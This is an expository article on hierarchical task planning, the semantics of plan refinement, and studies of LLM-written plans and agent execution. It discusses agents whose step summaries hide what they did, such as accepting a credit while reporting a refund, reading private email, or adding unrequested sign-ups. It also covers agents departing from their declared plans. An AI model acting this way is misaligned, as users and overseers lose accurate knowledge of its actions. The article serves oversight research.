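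Either property can fail for the refund. If the entry for "refund the card" lists an open phone line as a precondition but the online method doesn't need one, a detailed solution may exist where no abstract one does, so the upward property fails. If the entry lists "card refunded" as an effect but the only method issues a credit, the abstract plan reaches the goal but no refinement does, so the downward property fails. The downward property also fails for "move" when the hand is closed and nothing in the domain can open it, because "move" is then an abstract solution that the robot can never carry out. Satisfying all four formal legality criteria therefore doesn't ensure downward refinement. Olz and colleagues remark that few results exist on either property.

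Marthi, Russell and Wolfe took a different route in 2007 with what they called *angelic semantics*. They describe a high-level step by the set of states that its refinements can reach, instead of a single list of effects. For a plan of two steps h₁ and h₂ that starts in state s, the reachable set is

Reach(s, [h₁, h₂]) = ⋃ Reach(s′, h₂), over all s′ in Reach(s, h₁).

The plan is a solution if at least one state in this set satisfies the goal. Cancelling the booking leads to a single state, where only "refund due" is true. From there, "refund the card" can lead to a state with the money on the card or to one with a travel credit. The first state meets the goal "card refunded", so the high-level plan is a solution. The semantics is "angelic" because the planner makes the remaining choice and can pick the outcome that meets the goal.

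Under this definition, the upward and downward properties both hold automatically, since a high-level plan counts as a solution exactly when one of its refinements works. Reachable sets can be enormous, so the planner uses two approximations. The first contains every reachable state and perhaps some others, so if none of its states meets the goal, the planner can discard the plan. The second contains only reachable states, so if one of them meets the goal, the planner can commit to the plan. If the first set contains a goal state but the second doesn't, the planner has to break the steps down further.

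The definition also covers side effects that the legality criteria miss, because a reachable state includes everything the actions changed. Bercher and colleagues point out that the definition applies only to methods with a fixed order of steps. According to Olz and colleagues, Marthi and his co-authors also give no procedure for creating the approximations or checking them. A modeller who writes a wrong approximation has the same problem as in the bad refund method, where nothing connects the label to the actions.

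### Some refinement or every refinement

These notions differ most in how many refinements they cover. The table applies them to a domain where "refund the card" has two methods, card and credit. The step's entry declares "card refunded", and the user wants the money on the card.

| Notion | Which refinements it covers | Result for "refund the card" |
|---|---|---|
| Legality criteria | One method at a time | The card method passes and the credit method fails |
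| Mandatory preconditions | Every refinement that can run to the end | A refund must be due |
| Guaranteed effects | Every refinement that can run to the end | The refund is no longer due |
| Possible effects | At least one | Money on the card, or a travel credit |
| Downward refinement property | At least one for each abstract solution | Satisfied, because the card method works |
| Angelic solution | At least one | The plan counts as a solution |

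The upward solution property is missing from the table because it runs the other way, from a detailed solution to an abstract one.

A guarantee that some refinement works is useful to a planner that searches for that refinement before it acts. It is much less useful to a person who approves the line "refund the card" and leaves the choice of sub-steps to an agent. The plan is sound in the angelic sense, but the agent can still accept the travel credit. The person can infer the outcome from that line only if every refinement the agent might choose puts the money on the card.

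Even guaranteed effects cover only refinements that can run to the end, not runs that stop halfway. That restriction works for a planner because it discards the other refinements before anything happens. An agent that acts one click at a time may find out that a refinement is impossible only after starting it. If it presses Cancel and the refund page then fails to load, the booking is gone, and the guarantee for "cancel and refund" doesn't cover that outcome.

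## Describing executed actions in high-level terms

A planner starts with a high-level step and looks for actions that carry it out, whereas someone reviewing an agent's finished work has a log of actions and needs to find which high-level description is true of them. Hierarchical task network (HTN) plan verification solves only part of the reviewer's problem, since it takes the tasks as given and checks whether they could have produced the logged actions.

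Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) give a more general treatment in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, which extends their *Abstraction in Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2017). The situation calculus is a logical language for reasoning about change. It represents a *situation* as a history, which consists of the initial situation S₀ and the actions performed since then. A designer uses this language to write a detailed theory and a general theory of the same agent, then connects the two.

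### The refinement mapping

A *refinement mapping*, m, connects the high-level description to the low-level one. It maps each high-level action A to m(A), a small program of low-level actions that may contain choices, loops and tests. It also maps each high-level fact F to m(F), the low-level condition under which F holds.

Banihashemi and colleagues give the example of a shipment going from a warehouse to a café. They map the high-level action "deliver" to "unload, then get a signature", and the high-level fact "delivered" to "unloaded and signed". Standard HTN planning has no equivalent of the fact mapping, which lets a checker test "delivered" against the detailed state.

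A mapping for the invented travel booking could look like this:

| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| Step: cancel the booking | Open the booking, then press Cancel |
| Step: refund the card | Choose original payment method, then confirm refund |
| Step: take a credit | Accept default refund |
| Fact: money returned | Card refunded |

A mapping can be badly made, so the framework defines when the general theory is a *sound abstraction* of the detailed one. Roughly, every state of affairs that the detailed theory permits must have a high-level counterpart that agrees with it on all the high-level facts, and the two must keep agreeing as the agent acts. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the mapping passes three checks:

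1. Everything the general theory asserts about the start is true, in translation, in the detailed theory.
2. After any sequence of high-level steps, the translated precondition of each step holds exactly when its program can run to the end.
3. After any such sequence, the general theory correctly predicts which high-level facts each step will change.

The earlier entry for "move", which omitted the open hand, fails the second check if the hand can be closed at the start.

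Soundness has a useful consequence for someone who approves a step without seeing its sub-steps. If s and s′ are the results of two different refinements of the same high-level sequence, then any high-level statement φ satisfies

m(φ) holds in s if and only if m(φ) holds in s′.

So all the refinements that run to the end make the same high-level facts true. Suppose the designer gave "refund the card" two programs, one that sends money to the card and one that accepts a credit. "Money returned" would be true after one but not the other, so no general theory with that step and that fact could be sound. Banihashemi and colleagues recommend choosing vaguer facts (such as "refund settled") or splitting the step, as the table does.

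The result of a click also depends partly on the website. To cover such cases, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, divide each action into the agent's part and the environment's reaction. Their high-level action "drive and try to fix a flat tire" has three possible reactions: no flat, a flat that the agent repaired, and a flat it couldn't repair. A description of a past run can therefore include the outcome.

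They also address refinements that stop halfway, like a cancellation followed by a refund page that never loads. One condition requires that if a step's program can run to the end, every run ends properly. A weaker condition requires only that the agent have some strategy for finishing, whatever the environment does. The designer has to show that one of these conditions holds, which would be difficult for a website someone else runs.

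### When a log has one description

A high-level sequence describes a log if the log is one of its refinements. More than one sequence may describe the same log. In an example from Banihashemi and colleagues, step A can be carried out by C or D, and step B by D or E, so both A and B describe a log that contains only D.

Three conditions together ensure that a log has at most one complete description:

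- A complete run of one step is never a complete or partial run of a different step.
- Once a run of a step is complete, no further action can extend it.
- Every step produces at least one low-level action.

The first condition fails if the designer lists "accept default refund" under both "refund the card" and "take a credit". Both descriptions would then be true according to the mapping, although a customer would consider only the second one true.

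The second fails for a step "close the pop-ups" whose program allows closing one or more pop-ups, because two closings in the log could come from one such step or from two.

The third condition excludes a step like "check that the booking is refundable" if its program is only a test, because tests leave no entry in the log. Any log would fit both a description with the check and one without it. HTN domains with empty methods have the same problem. The designer could satisfy the condition by including opening the page with the refund terms in the step.

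The mapping in the table meets all three conditions. In the booking example, the agent opened the booking, pressed Cancel and accepted the default refund, so the mapping gives only one description, "cancel the booking, take a credit". This description doesn't depend on the agent's plan, so it can contradict the plan's third line, "refund the card". Researchers who compute phase labels from a coding agent's actions use this general kind of mapping.

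Uniqueness also requires a complete detailed theory of the starting situation. Without one, the same log can have different descriptions depending on facts that nobody recorded. Banihashemi and colleagues leave that problem for future work, but someone auditing a web agent usually faces it.

### Logs that fit only in part

If no sequence of steps produces the whole log, the framework uses the longest opening stretch, or prefix, that some sequence does produce. There is always exactly one longest prefix, though it may be empty. For example, if the agent had stopped after choosing the original payment method, the description would be "cancel the booking", with one click left over that begins "refund the card".

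The leftover part isn't always the beginning of a step. To ensure that it is, Banihashemi and colleagues also require that everything the agent can do is at least a partial run of some sequence of high-level steps.

Real logs would often break this constraint. If the agent first closes a cookie banner, and no step's program includes that click, the longest prefix is empty and the log has no description. If the banner appears between the cancellation and the refund, the description ends at "cancel the booking" and omits the travel credit. A practical tool would have to skip actions that match nothing, and somebody would have to decide which are safe to skip. Banihashemi and colleagues mention a milder version that applies the constraint only to behaviors a separate program allows the agent.

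A high-level description of executed actions can be used to infer the current state and what can happen next. In the shipment example, the agent takes one road from the warehouse to a junction and another to a place called L2. The description of these actions is "took route A". The general theory then implies that the shipment is at L2, that "deliver" can't come next, and that the agent can take either route B or route C to the café.

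The agent can't take route B because it passes through a place closed to express shipments, and this shipment is express. The general theory doesn't specify whether the shipment has priority, so B remains possible under that theory. The general theory is sound but not *complete*, meaning that it doesn't determine some high-level facts that the detailed theory does. Adding the missing priority and a full list of route connections makes it complete. A manager who read only the general account would believe nothing false about the past but might plan to use a route that wasn't available.

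### What a true description leaves out

When a log has a single description and every step in it is true, it's tempting to conclude that the user needs to see nothing else. The argument has five premises:

1. Each step is true of the actions under it.
2. Every action belongs to some step.
3. Every action belongs to only one step, so the reader can judge the steps separately.
4. The steps state every change that matters to the reader.
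5. The reader would accept any way of carrying out a step as readily as any other.

The conclusion is that a reader of the description knows enough to judge the run. Refinement consistency establishes only the first premise. The constraints on the mapping establish the second and third, but only if we assume that the agent's actions meet those constraints. The last two premises depend on what the reader cares about, so no property of the mapping can establish them without information about the reader.

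Pressing Cancel also ended the hotel reservation, a side effect that no step mentions. "Cancel the booking" is still a true description, but the fourth premise fails. Whether the general theory covers the lost reservation depends on its vocabulary. If the designer included the fact "hotel active", the third soundness check would require the theory to predict that cancelling the booking makes that fact false. If the designer left it out, the theory can be sound without mentioning the hotel.

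An agent can get the right result by means the user doesn't want. Suppose it needs the booking reference and can get it either from the user's travel account or by searching the user's private email. "Find the booking reference" is true in both cases, but many users would object to the second. This breaks the fifth premise. Soundness guarantees that the general theory can't distinguish the two, because all refinements of a step must leave the same high-level facts true. Similarly, in the extended tire example of Banihashemi and colleagues, an agent without a spare can buy a new tire or call a roadside service it subscribes to. Either way it can then fix the flat, but buying a tire involves a payment.

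A designer could add a fact such as "email searched" and split the step in two, which would turn the objection about means into one about a side effect. The two cases would still differ in practice, because a user can discover the lost hotel by looking at the account afterwards but could learn only from the log that the agent had read the email.

Sometimes one action serves two steps, as when a site has a single button that cancels the booking and refunds the card. The framework treats steps as running one after another, each with its own actions, so a single click can't count as both. If the designer lists the click under each step, the log describes it twice, as "cancel the booking" and "refund the card", and each description omits half of what happened. The uniqueness conditions forbid this, so the designer would have to write a combined step. With separate lines, the third premise is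 false, and a user who planned to stop the agent after "cancel the booking" and think about the refund would be too late. That wouldn't matter much if the money was on its way to the card, but the same button on another site might issue a credit instead.

While filling in the form, the agent ticks a box that signs the user up for marketing emails. This action serves no step, so the second premise fails. A designer could add a step called "other" for all such actions. The mapping could still meet the uniqueness conditions, and stray clicks would not cut the description short, but the user would learn only that something else had happened. That is still better than reporting nothing, since it gives the user a reason to open the detailed view.

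A defender of short descriptions can reply that every summary must omit something, since one that omitted nothing would be the log. On this view, the four cases show only that the summary didn't suit some readers' purposes. Banihashemi and colleagues similarly note that, in their framework, one detailed theory can have many abstractions that suit different purposes, and they consider how to specify those purposes an open question.

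The reply suggests a more careful claim, that a description is sufficient *for a question* if the answer follows from it. Soundness is valuable here because whatever the general theory implies about the high-level facts is then true, so a question like "Is the money back on my card?" gets a correct answer.

The weaker claim seems right, but it assumes that the user knows what to ask. A customer who has forgotten that the hotel was linked to the booking won't ask about the hotel. They might ask whether anything else changed, but the answer depends on the facts that the designer left out.

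A designer could partly answer it. In one of their 2023 examples, Banihashemi and colleagues add a low-level action that saves which roads are closed, so that the mapping can compare the roads before and after a check and report the changes. A similar action could save the state of the user's whole travel account and support a high-level fact such as "something else in the account changed". This would detect only changes that the detailed theory represents, so the designer would still have to think to include hotels.

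### Two experiments with readers

These arguments assume that people draw the right conclusions from high-level steps. One experiment tested whether it helps to state what the steps do. For *Towards Improving the Comprehension of HTN Planning Domains*, Olz, Wierzba and colleagues recruited 200 people with programming skills online and split them into two groups of 100. Everyone read a short tutorial on HTN planning and then studied a domain in which a robot arm draws the letters L and U by moving between nine positions. One group also saw preconditions and effects for the compound tasks, inferred automatically from the actions below them.

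Participants ticked the positions the arm would have visited by the end. They did this for the letter L from a given start, for L regardless of where the arm started, and for U. The group that saw the effects made a median of 6 mistakes, compared with 8 in the other group. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = .03), though not for any of the three tasks separately. The two groups found the exercise about equally hard.

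This modestly supports showing effects. The extra information contained the answers to the questions about L, yet at least half of the people who had it made six or more mistakes across the exercise. About two-thirds of participants reported trouble understanding or completing the tasks, and Olz and colleagues suspect their tutorial was inadequate. They also tested only correct effects, so the experiment doesn't show how readers cope when a step's stated effects leave something out.

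In the second experiment, from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan with up to three levels of steps, then turned each top-level step into one action. Participants were split into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the actions during execution. They were asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

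Three of the initial plans were correct and three were flawed. He and colleagues counted trust as *calibrated* if a participant trusted a plan that experts had given the top rating or distrusted any other plan. Depending on the group and task, 75% to 97% of participants had calibrated trust for the three tasks with correct initial plans, but only 3% to 27% did for the three with flawed ones.

The figures for the two groups that couldn't edit the plan are easiest to interpret, since everyone in them judged the same text. For the flawed plans, the share without calibrated trust is the share who trusted the plan. It ranged from 79% to 97%, while trust in the correct plans ranged from 81% to 97%. Averaged over tasks and groups, about 87% of these participants trusted the plan, whether it was flawed or correct.

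A plan step can look fine and still fail. In one example, the user wanted two currency exchanges, and the plan put both in one top-level step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it left out an exchange. The tutorial had explained this rule, but 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted the plan, and none of them got a correct result.

In other tasks, a good plan didn't always lead to a good outcome, or a flawed plan to a bad one. The trip-planning plan had the top rating, and 81% of participants in the same two groups trusted it, which counted as calibrated. But the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only 6% of runs ended correctly when users couldn't intervene during execution, compared with 23% when they could. Experts marked down the credit card plan, but the agent completed the task correctly in 72% to 78% of runs in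 those groups, so the participants who trusted that plan weren't being very careless.

Letting users edit the plans didn't improve calibration on any task and reduced it on the alarm-setting task. Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, although it improved the currency plan. Correcting the agent during execution didn't significantly affect whether participants judged the outcome accurately.

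He et al. suggest that users trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. The results fit that explanation, but the study didn't test it, since no group saw an implausible version of the same plan. All three flawed plans also belonged to tasks that pilot participants had rated as riskier, so comparing flawed and correct plans also means comparing different kinds of task.

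## Step hierarchies written by language models

Participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted flawed plans about as readily as correct ones. How much harm this does depends on how often a model's high-level steps fit their sub-steps, and on whether the steps are at a useful level of detail. Planning competitions test the fit most strictly, because each problem specifies the actions, compound tasks and methods, and a program can check the answer.

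### Decompositions scored by a verifier

*A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct on 614 problems from 15 domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, all with methods that put their sub-steps in a fixed order. The model had to write a plan and the decomposition behind it, without worked examples, feedback or a second attempt. The competition's official verifier scored each answer on four properties.

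| Score | What the verifier checks | Problems passed, of 614 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan feasibility | The plan has valid syntax | 190 |
| Plan correctness | The actions can run in order and reach a goal state | 25 |
| Decomposition feasibility | The decomposition has valid syntax | 16 |
| Decomposition correctness | The decomposition agrees with the plan | 0 |

Puerta-Merino and colleagues give the share of correct plans as 3% in their abstract and 4% in their results table. The table is right, since 25 of 614 is 4.1%.

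Formatting accounts for much of the zero score. The verifier could parse only 16 decompositions, and a model that gets 10% of parseable decompositions right would still score zero on 16 of them nearly one time in five.

The model also rarely produced a correct plan and a readable decomposition for the same problem. Freecell, a card game, supplied 18 of the 25 correct plans but none of the readable decompositions. Based on the totals for each domain, at most three problems had both. A plan counts as correct here if it runs and reaches the goal, so the model could find good actions without giving a usable account of which task each action served.

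The model is also old, and Puerta-Merino and colleagues blame its results on the transformer, the network behind language models, which does a fixed amount of computation however hard the problem is. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can do more computation on harder problems, and they plan much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested several generations of models on 360 newly generated planning tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, included in a revised version of the paper, solved 245, against 234 for the strongest conventional planner they ran. When they replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

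Those tasks have no hierarchy, though, and a correct answer is just a list of actions. The figure of zero is probably out of date, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the hierarchical test with 2026 models.

### Everyday goals and the steps under them

The best recent evidence on whether a model's steps achieve the goal in their heading comes from how-to instructions. In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, gave a model only the goal of each, and asked for the steps. A second model then judged whether the answer had a critical failure, meaning an error that prevents the reader from reaching the goal or makes the instructions unusable.

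One goal was to make cake flour from all-purpose flour. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave the steps as measuring the flour, sifting it several times and storing it in an airtight container. It left out the step of replacing two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch. A baker might do each of the listed steps, but together they produce only sifted all-purpose flour.

The judge passed 53.6% of Llama's plans and 92.1% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So a current model can usually break an ordinary goal into steps that appear to achieve it. But nobody carried out the steps, and the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 82.5% of a sample of 200 plans. The models may also have seen many of the wikiHow articles in training. On 214 procedures published in 2026, the share of valid plans was lower by an average of 16.2 percentage points across the 14 model configurations,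 although the two sets of procedures also differ in other ways.

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when it had to inspect a plan. Rahmani and colleagues replaced one step of a correct procedure with a step from another procedure in the same category, and the model identified the substituted step 66.5% of the time. When they shuffled the correct steps, it restored the original order for 63.0% of procedures, and for only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. The ordering score counts some workable orders as wrong, because some steps can safely change places. But the detection score is a reason for concern about having a model proofread its own decompositions.

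### Model plans compared with human subgoals

Agents on real websites have no official methods to compare against, so Aghzal and colleagues compared model-written plans with human ones. Their 104 web tasks came from a benchmark that marks "key nodes", points that human experts considered essential to each task. They used OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to turn these into short steps, then corrected the steps by hand. Three small, cheap models then wrote plans for the same tasks: gpt-5-nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

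Each model wrote one plan in plain language and one in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning problems. A line in a PDDL plan is an action name with its arguments, such as `(filter_by_price "low")`. A separate domain file defines each action's preconditions and effects.

A judge model, again gpt-5-nano, compared each plan with the human one. It sorted the human steps into four groups:

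- *Perfect match*: one model step has the same intent.
- *Decomposed*: several model steps together cover the human step.
- *Partial*: the model's step captures only part of the intent. For "Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015", a model wrote a filter for years before 2015, which loses the lower limit and 2015 itself.
- *Missing*: the model's plan has nothing corresponding.

It also counted *unmatched* steps, which are model steps that correspond to nothing in the human plan. The table gives perfect, decomposed, partial and missing steps as percentages of human steps, and unmatched steps as a percentage of the model's steps. The human plans averaged 3.04 steps.

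| Model and plan format | Perfect | Decomposed | Partial | Missing | Unmatched | Steps per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano, plain language | 60.6 | 29.5 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 29.4 | 5.51 |
| gpt-5-nano, PDDL | 67.7 | 22.7 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 4.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain language | 54.9 | 30.8 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 17.4 | 4.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, PDDL | 66.7 | 21.2 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 3.70 |
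| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain language | 61.4 | 18.5 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 21.6 | 3.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, PDDL | 64.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 12.4 | 18.3 | 3.19 |

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that PDDL plans align better with human ones. PDDL plans do have more perfect matches, but this gain comes almost entirely from the level of detail. If perfect and decomposed steps both count as covered, gpt-5-nano covered 90.1% of the human steps in plain language and 90.4% in PDDL, Gemini covered 79.9% and 80.4%, and Claude covered 85.7% and 87.9%. Writing in PDDL made the models use fewer lines for the same content and add fewer of their own.

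The formal meaning of PDDL is also unlikely to explain the result. The model wrote the plan before the domain file and was instructed to make the file's preconditions and effects consistent with that plan, so the file couldn't show that the plan was wrong. The terse notation may simply discourage rambling.

The human plans are an imperfect standard too. For the request "Find me the deals available for the Great escape park on sixflags", the human plan is to go to the park's page and then to its ticket store. The PDDL plan is to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals. A user would probably recognize the request more easily in the PDDL version. The key nodes mark points a run has to pass so that a benchmark can score it, and nobody chose them as an explanation. Aghzal and colleagues also report no manual check of the judge's matching, so the table depends on gpt-5-nano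 having applied these categories sensibly.

### Execution, replanning and the postcondition judge

When gpt-5-nano followed the human plans, it completed every subgoal in 38.5% of them and achieved the user's goal in 36.4% of the tasks. Claude succeeded on 29.2% and Gemini on 17.3%. Because these plans were sound, Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. Execution was worse with the models' plain-language plans than with the human plans, but nearly as good with PDDL plans.

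In these runs, 34.2% of gpt-5-nano's actions had no effect on the page, and 32.0% of its jumps to a web address led to pages that didn't exist. About one action in six took place outside the website the task was about. In one run, the agent was supposed to filter for the "Safety department" but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices. A user who saw only the subgoal and a tick beside it would have had no reason to suspect the mistake.

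The tick depends on the *postcondition judge*, the model that checks the result of each step. The judge, also gpt-5-nano, reads the subgoal, the current page and the history of actions, then outputs yes or no with a short explanation. Aghzal and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 41 (82%). They agreed with 43 of 50 verdicts on whether the whole task had succeeded.

An accuracy of 82% is respectable for a single step, but if errors were independent, the judge would get all the steps of a three-step plan right only about 55% of the time. Because the sample is small, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

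The judge's inputs can also mislead it. With the action set that Aghzal and colleagues call "expanded", the history includes the agent's stated reasons and its description of each action. In the invented travel booking, the agent might describe its click on the default refund as "refunding the card", and the judge would read that description as evidence. For PDDL plans, the judge also receives the domain file. If the model had listed "refund requested" as the only effect of "refund the card", the judge might well accept a travel credit as completing that step.

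If a subgoal kept failing, the agent could replan once. The new plans raised subgoal completion and task success, although Gemini gained little, but they resembled the human plans less. Perfect matches for gpt-5-nano fell from 60.6% to 56.1% in plain language and from 67.7% to 59.0% in PDDL, and the share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

Aghzal and colleagues treat the missing steps as a loss of quality, but some of them may be harmless. The replanning instructions tell the model to list only the remaining steps if it keeps the original plan, so completed steps should be absent. The better-performing plans looked less like human plans, which suggests that resemblance to a human plan is a poor guide to whether an agent can carry it out.

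### Steps finer than a human's

Aghzal and colleagues call the many decomposed steps over-specification. But splitting a step is an error only if the finer steps together fail to do what the coarser one states. The models' instructions also called for steps that were both "atomic" and high-level, two requirements that favor different levels of detail.

When an agent couldn't carry out a human subgoal as written, splitting it into finer steps made it executable in 68% of cases for plain-language plans and 73% for PDDL plans, though splitting a step that was already compact could make things worse. Some apparent execution failures may therefore come from human steps that were too coarse for these models. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which describes an agent for open-world video games, also notes that subtasks can be too abstract for the model that controls the keyboard and mouse, or so narrow that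 the planner has to intervene constantly. The system therefore limits its planner to subtask templates that specify when a subtask applies, what should be visible on completion and how many actions it may use.

People also disagree on the right level. In *STAGE* (2026), a study of robot instructions, human raters agreed well about which object an instruction referred to, but less well about the first subgoal it required. Agreement on the subgoal was 69.1%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.524 (corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). So a model that departs from one annotator's list hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

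A finer step is wrong when it loses something that the coarser step required. The human step "Add the highest rated activity to your wish list" corresponded to the PDDL steps `(select_top_result)` and `(add_to_wishlist)`, which is counted as a decomposition in the comparison. The top result is the highest rated only if the list is already sorted by rating. Otherwise, the two steps put the wrong activity on the wish list, and the decomposition breaks refinement consistency, as the travel credit does.

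A split is also wrong when it assumes facts about a page that the model hasn't seen. Asking for "the clearance filter" is reasonable only if the shop has one. The judge in the web study had an instruction to distinguish these harmful splits from ones that add clarity, but the alignment scores combine both kinds, so a reader can't tell from the 29.5% how many of the decomposed steps were a problem.

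Extra detail can also be important to the user. One plain-language plan for finding a men's winter coat in size Large on clearance has eight lines, the last of which is an instruction to broaden the size or drop the winter filter if nothing qualifies. That line is the most useful one for the user, who may not want a coat in another size or for another season, and a compact plan that stopped at "filter and select" would have omitted it. A line like this would probably count as unmatched in the comparison with a human plan.

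Training an agent only on task success does little to make its steps readable. *SCOPE* (2025) compares subgoals written by a language model with subgoals designed by hand for clarity, for an agent that crafts items in a text game. The model's subgoals were much harder to interpret, but the hand-designed ones raised the success rate by only 2%. Tuning subgoals for performance could therefore produce a hierarchy that helps the agent but that users can't understand.

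A finer step can therefore be an error only if it omits or assumes something. Otherwise, the level of detail is only a question of display. An interface could fold several fine steps under a general one, but the model must also write the general step, and in the web study it wrote a single flat list.

### Leaving the decomposition to a planner

A language model could instead write the rules and let a symbolic planner apply them. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash read English descriptions of 2,270 planning tasks and write two formal models of each, one in PDDL and one in HDDL. HDDL extends PDDL with compound tasks and methods. A planner then tried to load and solve each formal model.

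| Stage reached | Flat models (PDDL) | Hierarchical models (HDDL) |
|---|---|---|
| Software could parse the output | 757 (33.35%) | 903 (39.78%) |
| Planner could load the model | 461 (20.31%) | 30 (1.32%) |
| Planner found a plan | 401 (17.67%) | 17 (0.75%) |

The comparison puts the hierarchical models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the English descriptions list every action but contain no compound tasks or methods, so Gemini had to invent the whole hierarchy. Some failures also seem to come from trouble with the output template. The parser rejected all 600 hierarchical models for Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, but accepted 423 of 600 for Mystery, a version of it with disguised names.

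Flat planning has improved here too, as it has on the competition problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four datasets from the same benchmark, with or without PDDL. No comparable figure appears to exist for hierarchical models.

Puerta-Merino and colleagues are more worried about a failure that their table can't show. In one of their examples, the method for moving a block to the table omits the sub-step of unstacking it. The planner still accepts the model and finds a plan, because it can't detect that the method is missing a step. Comparing the result with a reference plan doesn't reliably reveal the omission, since a good model can produce a different plan and a bad one can produce the same plan by chance. HTN plan verification can't detect the omission either, because it assumes the methods are correct.

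In *ChatHTN* (2025), a symbolic planner decomposes tasks and calls ChatGPT only when no method applies, then returns to ordinary planning. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) adds a component that turns each model-written decomposition into a general method, so that the planner can reuse it for other instances of the task and call the model less often.

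In their later system, the planner checks each proposal against the task's declared preconditions and effects, but a proposal can pass and still be a mistake. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, found that the model's decompositions were occasionally "locally valid but globally flawed". In a delivery problem, for example, a truck might take a package to an airport as the step states, although no flight from there reaches the destination. The error appears only later, and the planner then has to work backwards one step at a time, querying the model again. With a limit of 30 requests, the system failed on the medium and large problems in two of four domains.

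The system did much better when it learned its methods in advance. The model solved tiny versions of the problems and marked which actions carried out which task. The system then practised on those tasks, from the simplest to the most general, and could solve the larger problems mostly with methods it already had. A user watching a flawed run would see steps that were each true, with no sign that the plan was heading for a dead end.

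Models can also help without writing any part of the hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) kept the competition's methods and had models write only *heuristics*, functions that estimate how much work remains so that the planner can try promising decompositions first. The planner never discards an option because of its estimate. A bad heuristic can slow the planner down, but it can't make it accept an invalid decomposition.

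The model-written heuristics solved 143 of 180 problems from seven domains, compared with 132 and 130 for two standard heuristics in the same planner. That result used one model and one search algorithm per domain, both fixed in advance, but took the best of that model's candidate heuristics on each problem. PANDA, the leading HTN planner, solved 153 in its best configuration. The models often had trouble with the programming interface. Of the 928 heuristics they wrote, 365 failed an automatic check before testing, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each passed it in only one of six domains.

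This arrangement keeps the HTN guarantee only where people have already written the methods, as they have for competition domains. A travel site doesn't come with methods for cancelling a booking, so an agent there has to make up its own steps.

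## Whether agents carry out the steps they declare

An HTN planner can't depart from its plan, because the plan is itself the sequence of actions. A language-model agent can write a sensible list of steps, show it to the user and then do something else. In September 2026, Oota and colleagues compared the steps that agents declared with the actions in their trajectories. They ran three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks:

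- ALFWorld has 134 household tasks in a simulated home that the agent explores through text commands.
- Mind2Web has 1,341 multi-step tasks on websites.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug reports from real software projects, and the agent has to fix the code.
- WebArena has 204 tasks on sites such as GitLab, Reddit and a shop.

An agent could take at most 24 actions per task. The team ran nearly every combination with three random seeds and averaged the results.

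### The three conditions

The no-plan agents received only the task and acted step by step. The others first chose a kind of plan. Plan+ReAct agents could read their plan but didn't have to follow it. Under what Oota and colleagues call Planning-as-Routing, ordinary code ran the task in the chosen form.

The model has four kinds to choose from:

- A *predefined* plan is a fixed list that the agent may not revise.
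- A *sequential* plan proceeds one step at a time, and the agent may rewrite the remaining steps after each result.
- A *hierarchical* plan splits the task into subgoals and the subgoals into smaller units.
- A *search* plan consists of several competing plans. The agent tries each from a fresh start, and a model acting as judge picks the best attempt.

### Matching actions to declared steps

To measure how often Plan+ReAct agents kept to their plans, Oota and colleagues wrote a verifier that uses fixed rules instead of a model. It first removes any text in the plan that doesn't describe an executable action. It then matches each remaining step to the executed actions by intent and target, with separate rules for each benchmark. A run counts as keeping its structure if every remaining step has a match and the matches come in the declared order. The agent may take other actions in between.

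One of their ALFWorld examples is a plan to put two pillows on a sofa. The agent took twelve actions. Applying the rules by hand gives this result:

| Declared step | Matching actions |
|---|---|
| 1. Look around and find a pillow | None needed, since the step names no household action |
| 2. Go there and take the pillow | 2. go to armchair 1; 3. take pillow 1 |
| 3. Go to the sofa and put the pillow on it | 6. go to sofa 1; 7. put pillow 1 on sofa 1 |
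| 4. Look around and find the second pillow | None needed |
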